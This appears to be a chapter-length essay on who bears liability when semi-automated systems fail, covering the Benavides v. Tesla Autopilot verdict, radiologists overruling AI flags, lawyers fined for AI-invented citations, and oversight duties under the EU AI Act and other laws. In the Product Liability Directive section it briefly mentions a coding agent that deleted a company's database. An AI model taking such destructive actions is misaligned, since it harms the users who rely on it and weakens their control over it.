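*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers, Siebert and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people blame drivers because they don't realise how hard it is to take over from a machine. Participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. If jurors think the same way, expert evidence about vigilance may not change their verdicts much.

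BBC Science Focus' *Human drivers should not be responsible for accidents caused by autonomous vehicles* (2022) describes a similar result in a classroom. The columnist presents the Tempe crash to students as a hypothetical, hinting at the limits of human attention and leaving out what the driver was watching. About half still blame the driver rather than the company. This is an anecdote, and an even split isn't clear evidence of bias, since the real driver had working brakes and a clear view.

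Other studies have found that people judge machines more harshly than humans. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people considered how difficult the situation was but still blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers for mistakes. *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human-Automation Cooperation* (Liu and Du, 2022) found that people assigned more blame when automation caused a crash than when a human did.

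These results are compatible with those of Awad and colleagues if people blame a machine heavily when it fails alone but less when its human partner also fails. A manufacturer could then expect less blame if its system has a human overseer, even one who rarely prevents accidents, which would give it a reason to keep a person in the loop for show.

The studies measure opinions about short written stories, whereas a real jury spends days or weeks hearing evidence, including internal company documents, and has to agree on a verdict. The jury may also know that the company can pay the damages and the driver can't.

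### Mock jurors and the missed scan

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in a hypothetical malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. They randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI and what the AI had found. The table shows the percentage of participants who thought the radiologist had failed to meet their duty of care.

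| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3 | 65.2 |
| AI also missed it | 50.0 | 63.5 |
| AI flagged it | 72.9 | 78.7 |

The patient's injury and the radiologist's mistake were the same in every version. Compared with using no AI, the percentage was about 17 points higher for the brain bleed and 14 points higher for the cancer when the radiologist had overruled an AI flag. When the AI had also missed the problem, the radiologist got little protection, and the small differences from the group without AI could easily be due to chance.

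This gives radiologists an incentive to order unnecessary follow-up tests. Suppose software flags 100 scans and only five show a real problem. A radiologist who correctly dismisses the other 95 flags gets no credit in court, because none of those patients will sue. But a single wrong dismissal leaves a record that a jury may hold against the radiologist. The safest choice for the radiologist is to order follow-up tests for all 100 patients, even though 95 don't need them.

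Participants tended to be more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong. This makes sense, because ignoring a flag is less careless if most flags are false. Courts could allow this evidence, but a hospital would need to have measured the error rate on its own patients.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) also found that people can favour following an AI's advice. They asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had harmed a patient after receiving an AI's advice on treatment. Doctors seemed more reasonable if they accepted advice to give the standard treatment than if they rejected it. Rejecting advice to give an unusual treatment did not protect them in the same way.

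A radiologist could also avoid the problem by not using AI. *Who Is Liable When AI Kills?*, an opinion article in Scientific American, predicts that users will do this if they alone are liable for potentially fatal errors. In breast screening, radiologists could then miss extra cancers like those they found with AI support in the MASAI trial.

### The crash in Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla has usually defended itself in court by blaming the driver. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, this defence succeeded in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in which the driver had been drinking. *Benavides v. Tesla* was the first of these cases in which the victim was a third party.

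On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, turned on. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph while the car continued to steer itself.

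McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at that speed. He knew that Autopilot would not stop at stop signs, but testified that he expected it to stop for a parked car. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it neither sounded a warning nor braked. About a minute earlier, it had displayed a message on the dashboard that cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it.

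McGee had also had 23 "strikeouts" in three months of ownership, in which the car shut off Autopilot because he was inattentive. He often pulled over, put the car into Park and back into Drive, and switched Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

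A strikeout is an incentive, but McGee could undo it in seconds. One of the plaintiffs' experts suggested disabling automatic steering for a week after three strikeouts. McGee bought the car partly to help with a 100-mile drive, so losing the feature for a week would have inconvenienced him.

Tesla wrote in its manual that automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers use it on the road where this crash happened. After an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. The plaintiffs argued that Cadillac's competing system already had this restriction.

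Tesla argued that McGee was the only cause. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot, and the plaintiffs' experts admitted that he might have reached for his phone in any car. Judge Beth Bloom replied that an injury can have more than one legal cause. She found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that Autopilot's design had made McGee complacent, and let the claims about defective design and inadequate warnings go to trial.

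### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* puts total compensatory damages at about $129 million. According to Insurance Journal (2026), Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

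Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had earlier refused an offer to settle for $60 million. After the verdict, Tesla asked the judge to overturn the award, grant a new trial or reduce the damages. She refused in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal court. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

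Much of the appeal concerns punitive damages. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reject the whole judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's compensatory share. In its motion to the trial judge, Tesla (2025) argued that the Constitution caps punitive damages at the amount of that share. The table shows what Tesla would pay, in millions of dollars, if its compensatory share stays the same.

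| Result on punitive damages | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Award stands | 200 | 243 |
| Three times compensatory share | 128 | 170 |
| Equal to compensatory share | 43 | 85 |
| None | 0 | 43 |

If the court removed all punitive damages, Tesla would pay less, excluding legal costs, than the $60 million settlement it refused. A company that expected this result would have little reason to settle early.

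The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to punishing the company when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But a driver can cause most of a crash while the manufacturer recklessly ignores a danger it knows about. Florida sets a very high standard for such recklessness, which in car cases means a disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. A Florida appeals court had refused to allow punitive damages in a similar case, *Tesla v. Banner*, but Judge Bloom thought the evidence in *Benavides* was stronger, partly because it indicated that Tesla knew of the danger and could have restricted Autopilot.

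### What the verdict does to Tesla's incentives

Under manufacturer residual liability, Tesla would have paid nothing, because McGee was careless. The jury instead divided the loss, and even a one-third share can give a manufacturer a strong incentive to spend on research. In the earlier illustration, the total cost was 503 when the law required more care than the operator could manage, because the manufacturer never paid. If the manufacturer had to pay a third of the loss after every accident, it would spend about 13 on research, and the total cost would fall to about 54.

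That calculation assumes that the manufacturer pays after every accident. Tesla doesn't, because a plaintiff must sue, find experts and prove a defect. Economists often justify punitive damages as making up for the cases in which a company escapes paying. The $243 million that Tesla would pay is nearly twice the total harm the jury found. Paying that much after every similar crash would be excessive, but if Tesla paid after only about half of them, its average payment per crash would roughly equal the harm.

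Tesla says that the verdict creates the wrong incentives, because manufacturers will drop safety features for fear of being punished when drivers misuse them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) makes the same argument and calls such liability an "innovation tax". How convincing this is depends on the feature. The brief lists three things that the plaintiffs said the car should have had:

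- **Geofencing**, which would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot on that road.
- **A camera that monitors the driver**, to check that he was paying attention.
- **Automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane**, such as the parked Tahoe.

The argument is strongest for braking. A car that brakes for objects beside the road will sometimes brake for no reason, and the car behind may hit it. Tesla also says no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. Emergency braking prevents many rear-end crashes, so many people would be hurt if manufacturers responded to the verdict by removing it.

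The argument is weaker for geofencing and driver monitoring. A manufacturer can reduce its liability by adding them, without removing any safety feature. The company might also stop selling partial automation, but IIHS found no convincing evidence that it prevents crashes. Drivers would lose some convenience, and perhaps the benefits of better versions later.

The verdict could also change what manufacturers want to record. Guerra and colleagues expected companies to collect data that could prove an operator was careless. Tesla's records showed that McGee was repeatedly inattentive, but they also helped the plaintiffs argue that Tesla knew this and did too little. A company could respond by acting on signs of inattention or by collecting less data, and only the first would make its cars safer.

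Manufacturers also face less legal risk if victims can't get a car's records. In October 2025, the judge sanctioned Tesla for deliberate violations, according to Electrek. Tesla had denied that certain records of the crash existed, but an independent researcher recovered them. In its August motion, Tesla had argued that the court had already rejected claims that it withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith.

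### What it does to drivers

The jury assigned McGee about two-thirds of the responsibility, or roughly $86 million of the compensatory damages. Hardly any driver could pay that, and the terms of his settlement are not public. For a driver with $1 million in assets and insurance, owing $86 million is no worse than owing $43 million, so moving a third of the loss to Tesla does little to reduce the driver's incentive to be careful.

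The verdict doesn't do much more to deter drivers either. The risk to his own life did not stop McGee from taking his eyes off the road, and a driver reaching for a phone is probably not thinking about a lawsuit that might follow years later. Losing Autopilot for a week would be a smaller penalty, but it would be nearly certain and arrive within minutes. Only the manufacturer can build that penalty into the car, so the verdict may change drivers' behaviour mostly by giving Tesla a reason to do so.

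### Later settlements

Tesla has since settled similar cases before they reached a jury. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) describes one that Johna Story's daughter brought against both Tesla and the driver. A Tesla using Full Self-Driving hit and killed Story in 2023 after she stepped out of her vehicle on an Arizona highway to help direct traffic around an earlier crash.

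In September 2026, Tesla settled a suit over a 2023 crash in California in which a Model S with Autopilot on hit a parked fire truck, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), reports that the judge had allowed the plaintiffs to pursue a claim that Tesla misled buyers about Autopilot.

The terms of both settlements are secret. The *Benavides* verdict probably raised the price of settling, because plaintiffs can now cite a $243 million jury award, but Tesla also settled cases before that verdict. Secret settlements can still deter Tesla, which knows what it paid. Other manufacturers learn less from them about what a weak driver-monitoring system might cost, and the settlements keep evidence about the design out of a public trial.

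### Lawyers who file invented citations

Lawyers offer a better test of whether penalties make a human reviewer more careful. A lawyer who uses AI to draft a court document is in the loop, because the draft has no effect until someone files it. AI systems sometimes invent court cases, but a lawyer can usually check within a minute or two whether a case exists. The court also knows who signed the document. The lawyer can choose when to check and take as long as necessary, unlike a driver watching an empty road.

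The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for legal research and asked it whether a case it had supplied was real. Another, Peter LoDuca, signed the resulting document without checking the citations. When the airline's lawyers could not find several of the cases, the court asked for copies, and the passenger's lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had also invented.

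In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions. He objected to their failure to check the AI's work, and especially to their standing by the cases after the court had questioned them, but not to lawyers using AI.

Some later penalties have been much heavier. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), two law firms had to pay about $31,000 after filing a brief in which roughly nine of 27 citations were wrong and at least two of the cited authorities did not exist. One lawyer had used AI to produce an outline, and colleagues at the other firm worked from it without knowing that AI had been used or checking the citations. In another case, a federal judge in Oregon later imposed about $110,000 in fines and costs. These are prominent cases, and many courts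 still give only a warning or a small fine.

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case. She reasoned that if fines and embarrassment deterred lawyers, there would not be so many earlier cases to cite.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a database of court decisions from around the world that deal with material invented by AI. It contained more than 500 cases by November 2025 and more than 1,200 by April 2026. This growth doesn't show that sanctions have failed, because the number of recorded cases also depends on how many people use AI and how many invented citations courts notice.

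As a hypothetical example, suppose sanctions make lawyers more careful while AI becomes more popular and courts get better at spotting invented cases.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Documents drafted with AI | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Share with an invented citation | 1% | 0.25% |
| Documents with an invented citation | 100 | 500 |
| Share that courts notice | 20% | 50% |
| Recorded cases | 20 | 250 |

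The number of recorded cases rises more than twelvefold, even though the chance that any one document contains an invented citation falls by three quarters. Recorded cases could also rise if sanctions were failing, so the count can't show whether sanctions work.

Charlotin said in 2025 that most of the cases in the database came from people representing themselves, not from lawyers. A court can fine these people or dismiss their claims, but they have no licence to practise law that it could threaten, and few of them will have read about *Mata*. Decisions also come some time after filings, so one published this month may concern a document filed before the last round of heavy fines.

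A better test would be to check every citation in a random sample of court documents and calculate how often lawyers who used AI cited cases that don't exist. Researchers could then compare this rate before and after courts introduced heavier penalties. They would need a way to tell which lawyers had used AI, since lawyers might not want to admit it.

Heavier penalties could help. Suppose checking the citations in a brief takes 40 minutes and costs $200 of a lawyer's time. If skipping the check creates a 2 per cent chance of filing an invented case, and courts notice half of these, a $5,000 fine costs the lawyer an average of $50 per skipped check. A $31,000 fine costs $310, more than the $200 saved. With the added damage to a lawyer's reputation, even the smaller fine could be enough, but only if the lawyer knows that AI invents cases and doesn't assume a colleague has checked.

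None of these sanctions applied to a company that made the AI, so they gave developers little direct reason to reduce invented citations. A law firm that deploys the AI and risks a fine can require a program to look up every citation before anyone files a document. This would catch most invented cases, however tired or rushed the lawyer was, but someone would still have to read the real cases to make sure they support the argument.

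## Laws that require human oversight or assign liability

Lawyers face fines for invented citations only after the mistake, but legislators can act earlier and regulate other parties. Some laws require companies to make human oversight possible before anyone uses a system, while others determine who pays if an accident still happens.

### The EU AI Act's duties on manufacturers and deployers

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps to diagnose patients. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that these make up 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market.

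The manufacturer, which the Act calls the provider, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the law as it stood in July 2026, lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
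- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

Most of this list concerns what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access. The list does not require a person to approve each output, so someone on the loop can satisfy it. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

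The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the authorities.

The Act does not limit how many outputs an overseer can review in an hour or how long a shift can last, and it lets deployers organise their own resources. A hospital could therefore give a well-trained radiologist 15 seconds for each scan. A regulator might object that the radiologist lacks the "necessary support", but the Act does not specify how much support is necessary.

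Manufacturers and deployers that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two. An employee who oversees the system faces no fine under either article, so the Act's fines fall on the companies that control the design and the working conditions.

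### When the duties start, and what they leave out

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including hiring and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

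The human oversight duties in Article 14 of the EU AI Act will cover only some semi-autonomous systems. They will usually apply to software that reads medical scans, because it counts as a medical device. Cars come under separate vehicle-safety law, which the EU intends to update with similar requirements. The 2026 amendments treat machinery, including factory robots, in a similar way. A coding agent is high-risk only if someone uses it for one of the Act's listed purposes, so Article 14 doesn't require most developers of coding agents to improve their approval prompts.

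Systems already on the market are also exempt unless their design changes significantly after the start date. If a company has sold one unit of a model by then, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. The exemption gives companies a reason to release products before the start date and to avoid redesigning them afterwards. For example, a company might hesitate to replace a confusing alarm if regulators could treat the change as significant.

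The amended law weakened a duty that already applies. Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

### Why a duty to make people aware of bias is hard to enforce

Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, in this case automation bias. They see a mismatch because the manufacturer must enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, but the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload, training and fatigue. The article on deployers' duties does not mention the bias. They argue that courts should read the two articles together and hold deployers responsible for the causes that deployers control.

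Awareness is a state of mind, so a manufacturer could put a warning about automation bias in the manual and claim that it had enabled overseers to be aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because the EU AI Act requires oversight to be effective. They argue that evidence of biased overseers could show that a company had failed in its duty.

That evidence is hard to get. Suppose a radiologist working alone misses 20 of every 100 errors, and misses 30 when an AI system has made the same errors first. Ten of the 30 misses are extra, but nobody can tell from a single case whether it is one of those ten. Researchers would need to test about 300 errors with the AI and 300 without it to detect this difference reliably. Few courts could order such an experiment after one accident, and psychologists have no accepted standard test for automation bias that could replace it.

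A court may not know the right answer either. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from earlier work, a company's hiring software is supposed to select women at a rate at least 80 per cent of the rate for men. It invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview, a ratio of 75 per cent. The overseer accepts the result, which could reflect automation bias or a sensible judgment that a difference of one person proves little.

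Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is the most practical form of proof for now. A psychologist could examine the overseers' training, workload and the time stamps on their decisions. Such testimony is more promising for showing that a deployer created bad conditions than for showing what an overseer was thinking. If logs show that an overseer approved 400 job rejections in an hour, the court hardly needs to know whether the overseer was aware of automation bias.

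Enforcement could also lead companies to overcorrect. A manufacturer that fears a fine for automation bias might design its system to make overseers doubt every output. If overseers then rejected correct outputs, the harm would fall on the deployer and the people affected.

To address these problems, Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards still being written for the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI. They mention testing each oversight arrangement for bias as a possible "gold standard", but expect legislators to consider it too expensive. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) similarly argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily establish whether oversight is effective. For example, a checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button, but checking whether anyone presses it in time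 requires a test with real errors.

Manufacturers can also avoid the duties altogether. A system on the list of sensitive uses can escape the high-risk category if its manufacturer judges that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only checks a decision a person has already made. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can make such a supporting role decisive. The exemption could therefore reward a company for adding a human reviewer who doesn't affect the outcome.

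### The revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless, as the law firm Covington (2025) explains. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. A manufacturer can also be liable for faulty updates, or for failing to provide security updates while it controls the software, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

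This differs from the manufacturer residual liability that Guerra and colleagues proposed. The table shows who would have to compensate a careful bystander injured by a semi-autonomous system.

| | Manufacturer residual liability | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Operator careful, no defect | Manufacturer | Nobody under the directive |
| Operator careful, defect | Manufacturer | Manufacturer |
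| Operator careless, no defect | Operator | Nobody under the directive, but the operator may owe damages under national law |
| Operator careless, defect | Operator | Manufacturer, which may be able to recover some of the money from the operator |

When a careless operator and a defective product together injure a bystander, the directive gives the manufacturer a stronger incentive than residual liability does, because the operator's carelessness does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the bystander. The manufacturer can seek a contribution from the operator, but many operators could not pay much of it. But if the injured person is the careless operator, a court can reduce or refuse compensation.

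Manufacturers pay nothing under the directive when a product has no defect, so the directive gives them no financial reason to make a product safer than people are entitled to expect.

The directive also makes claims easier for victims to prove. According to law firm Reed Smith's update *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), courts can order companies to disclose evidence in an understandable form. They can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove, or if the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule. Once Article 14 applies, a patient could therefore argue that a diagnostic system was defective because nobody could oversee it effectively, but no court has yet ruled on that argument.

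By default, a manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when it released the product. This defence could matter a great deal for AI systems, whose developers often cannot predict how they will fail. Countries may depart from the rule. Reed Smith reports that Finland will not allow the defence, while Germany keeps it.

The directive also does not cover some of the accidents described earlier. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for data they use professionally, so the directive would not have helped PocketOS when a coding agent deleted its database. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries even if it is not at fault, but not for money the agent loses.

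Many countries were behind schedule in late summer 2026. Reed Smith counted three that had finished changing their laws (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky reports that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Victims in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on its old law, because people generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company. The new rules cover only products that reach the market after 8 December, so older products stay under the old law everywhere.

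The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 to help victims sue companies whose carelessness with AI had harmed them, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough. Without such a law, someone harmed because a deployer overworked the people overseeing its AI must usually rely on national negligence law.

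### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a self-driving feature only if the car can drive safely and legally without a person watching it and ready to intervene. While an authorised feature is driving, the person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, cannot be convicted of offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding. They remain responsible for other matters, such as insurance.

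The company behind the feature is responsible for how the car drives. Regulators can fine it, order it to fix problems, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. Giving regulators false safety information, or withholding safety information they need, can also be a crime.

The user-in-charge's immunity covers criminal law. An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, deals with compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim therefore doesn't have to work out whether the software or a person was at fault before getting paid.

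A user-in-charge may still have to take over. The car must give a clear warning and enough time to respond, and it must deal safely with a person who doesn't respond. Once that time runs out, the immunity ends. Responding only to warnings is much less demanding than constant monitoring, but Bainbridge's concern about taking over at short notice still applies.

Drivers of Level 2 cars have to monitor the road, so they get no immunity. Rafaela Vasquez and George McGee would both have remained responsible under the Act. The Act addresses one possible cause of complacency by making it an offence to market a car in a way that is likely to confuse people about whether it can safely drive itself without monitoring. In 2025, the government said it aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

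### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. If they are sued over that harm, they cannot defend themselves by saying that the AI acted autonomously. The law does not require anyone to supervise the system, and it adds no new fine. A defendant may still win if the plaintiff cannot prove the rest of the case.

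The law is based on the premise that liability cannot deter a machine. If a court accepted the defence that only the AI was to blame, nobody who could have prevented the harm would be liable for it. The law may have little practical effect, because it is unclear how often this defence would have succeeded anyway.

AB 316 prevents defendants from blaming the machine, but they can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another person was partly at fault. A developer could argue, for example, that the user ignored a warning. The law therefore does not prevent the nearest human from becoming a moral crumple zone.

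### Human judgment over weapons

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires weapons designs to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It allows weapons that select and attack targets without further action by an operator if those weapons meet its other requirements, so it does not require a human in the loop.

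Those requirements apply to both the officials who develop and buy weapons and the people who use them. Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions, and operators need training and controls they can easily understand. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy defence secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Commanders and operators must use the weapons with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

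The main penalty for a poor design is that senior officials can refuse to approve it. The directive is an internal policy, so a civilian injured by such a weapon cannot sue under it. The civilian could not rely on the AI Act either, because it excludes military uses.

The word "appropriate" is useful because it lets the department vary human oversight with the situation. A ship's defences may have only seconds to stop a group of missiles, too little time for someone to approve each shot, but an attack on a building can often wait for a person to check the target. However, the word is so flexible that outsiders can hardly show that the department has broken the rule. A more precise rule could state what the commander must know before activating the weapon, how long it may operate, and over what area.

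### Can oversight rules make faulty systems look acceptable?

Ben Green's 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examines 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Green argues that most people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. The policies may then do harm because they make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms and to blame the overseers when something goes wrong.

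Johannes Walter, an economic researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, has a similar worry: "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

Suppose a benefits agency uses software that wrongly flags 1,000 people for fraud, and caseworkers correct 200 of the errors. If the agency would have used the software even without human oversight, the caseworkers have spared 200 people a false accusation. But if it could adopt the software only because it promised human oversight, that promise has led to 800 false accusations. Green's argument is strongest in the second situation. Counting the errors that overseers catch does not reveal which situation an agency is in.

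Green proposes moving the burden from individual overseers to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Johann Laux accepts that overseers are unreliable and proposes safeguards based on democratic theory, such as requiring overseers to justify their decisions and letting others review them. These measures could catch mistakes that a single overseer would miss, although a second reviewer may be as tired or as trusting as the first.

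Review before adoption cannot foresee every failure, so someone still needs the power to stop the system later. Green's demand for evidence is compatible with this. Before adopting the software, an agency can test how many planted errors its caseworkers catch, and keep human review if they do well. The MASAI trial shows that such evidence can be collected. Such testing may be too expensive for a small agency with a low-risk system, but it seems reasonable where a false accusation could make someone lose their income.

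### What is the human there to do?

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that legislators often fail to decide what they want the human to do. They call one common mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old engineering phrase for lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Legislators see that algorithms have weaknesses, assume people have the matching strengths, and add a person to the process. But the combination can create problems that neither has alone, such as automation bias.

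Crootof and colleagues distinguish several roles that a person might have:

- **Corrective:** catching errors or bias, or adapting a decision to unusual circumstances.
- **Resilience:** stopping the system or taking over in an emergency.
- **Justificatory:** giving reasons for a decision.
- **Dignitary:** treating the people affected with respect.
- **Accountability:** being someone to hold responsible.
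- **Stand-in:** showing that a human was involved, or representing human values.
- **Friction:** slowing the process down.
- **Warm body:** keeping a job for a person.
- **Interface:** helping people use the system.

These roles need different people and working conditions. A person who must catch errors needs time, information and practice, but one who slows a process down may need only the power to delay it. A law can therefore provide someone to blame without preventing accidents. Preventing accidents depends mostly on the corrective and resilience roles, though the friction role sometimes helps.

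Crootof and colleagues want legislators to choose a role for the human in the loop and regulate the whole system of people and machines. They cite railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as examples of successful regulation, and the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of what to avoid.

The final EU AI Act partly addresses these criticisms. Article 14 states that oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and Article 26 requires deployers to support the people who carry it out. Defenders of the Act can also argue that a law covering both hiring software and medical scanners cannot assign every overseer the same role. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that prescribing specific measures against automation bias for every use could miss important details of each setting.

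That explains why the Act does not choose the overseer's role itself, but not why it requires nobody else to choose one. Legislators could require each deployer to write down what its overseer must do and how it will check that the overseer can do it. A hospital might state that its radiologists must catch cancers the software misses. It could then test them on past scans with known results, which would be much harder if its policy mentioned only "human oversight".

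### Whether the rules have changed anyone's conduct

There is very little evidence on whether these laws reduce accidents, because most of them are too new. The AI Act's oversight duties have not started, the Product Liability Directive's deadline is days away, and Britain has not fully implemented its Act. AB 316 has been in force for less than a year, and lawsuits over serious accidents often take several years. Directive 3000.09 is much older, but the reviews it requires mostly happen in private, so outsiders can't easily tell which weapons it has changed.

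The law firm Reed Smith advises clients to prepare for the new liability rules by reviewing their insurance and supplier contracts and deciding who is responsible for safety updates. A clear duty to fix dangerous software could prevent accidents, but a contract that moves the cost to a supplier may only change who pays.

Since 2018, the EU's data protection law has restricted important decisions about people that rely solely on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to put a person in the process. In 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam found that people had little more than a symbolic role in Uber's decisions to remove drivers whom its software had linked to fraud. The EU's highest court ruled in the same year that a credit score could itself count as an automated decision if it played a decisive part in a lender's decision, even though the lender formally had the final say.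 Courts can therefore treat a decision as automated even when a person is formally involved, but these cases leave open how many companies gave their reviewers real influence because of the law.

Liability has changed companies' conduct in other industries, though not always in the way legislators wanted. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, found that innovation in medical implants fell substantially after liability risk rose sharply for the American companies that supplied materials for them. Something similar could happen if companies that supply AI models face large claims over products that other companies build with those models, although software suppliers may respond differently.

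The delays in Europe may help researchers test whether the AI Act's oversight duties improve oversight. From December 2027 to August 2028, the duties will apply to hiring software but not yet to diagnostic software. Researchers could plant errors in both before and during this period and see whether overseers of hiring software improve more at catching them, though some companies may change their practices before the duties apply. Comparing countries that adopt the Product Liability Directive on time with those that adopt it late would probably reveal less, because a manufacturer usually sells the same software across the EU.
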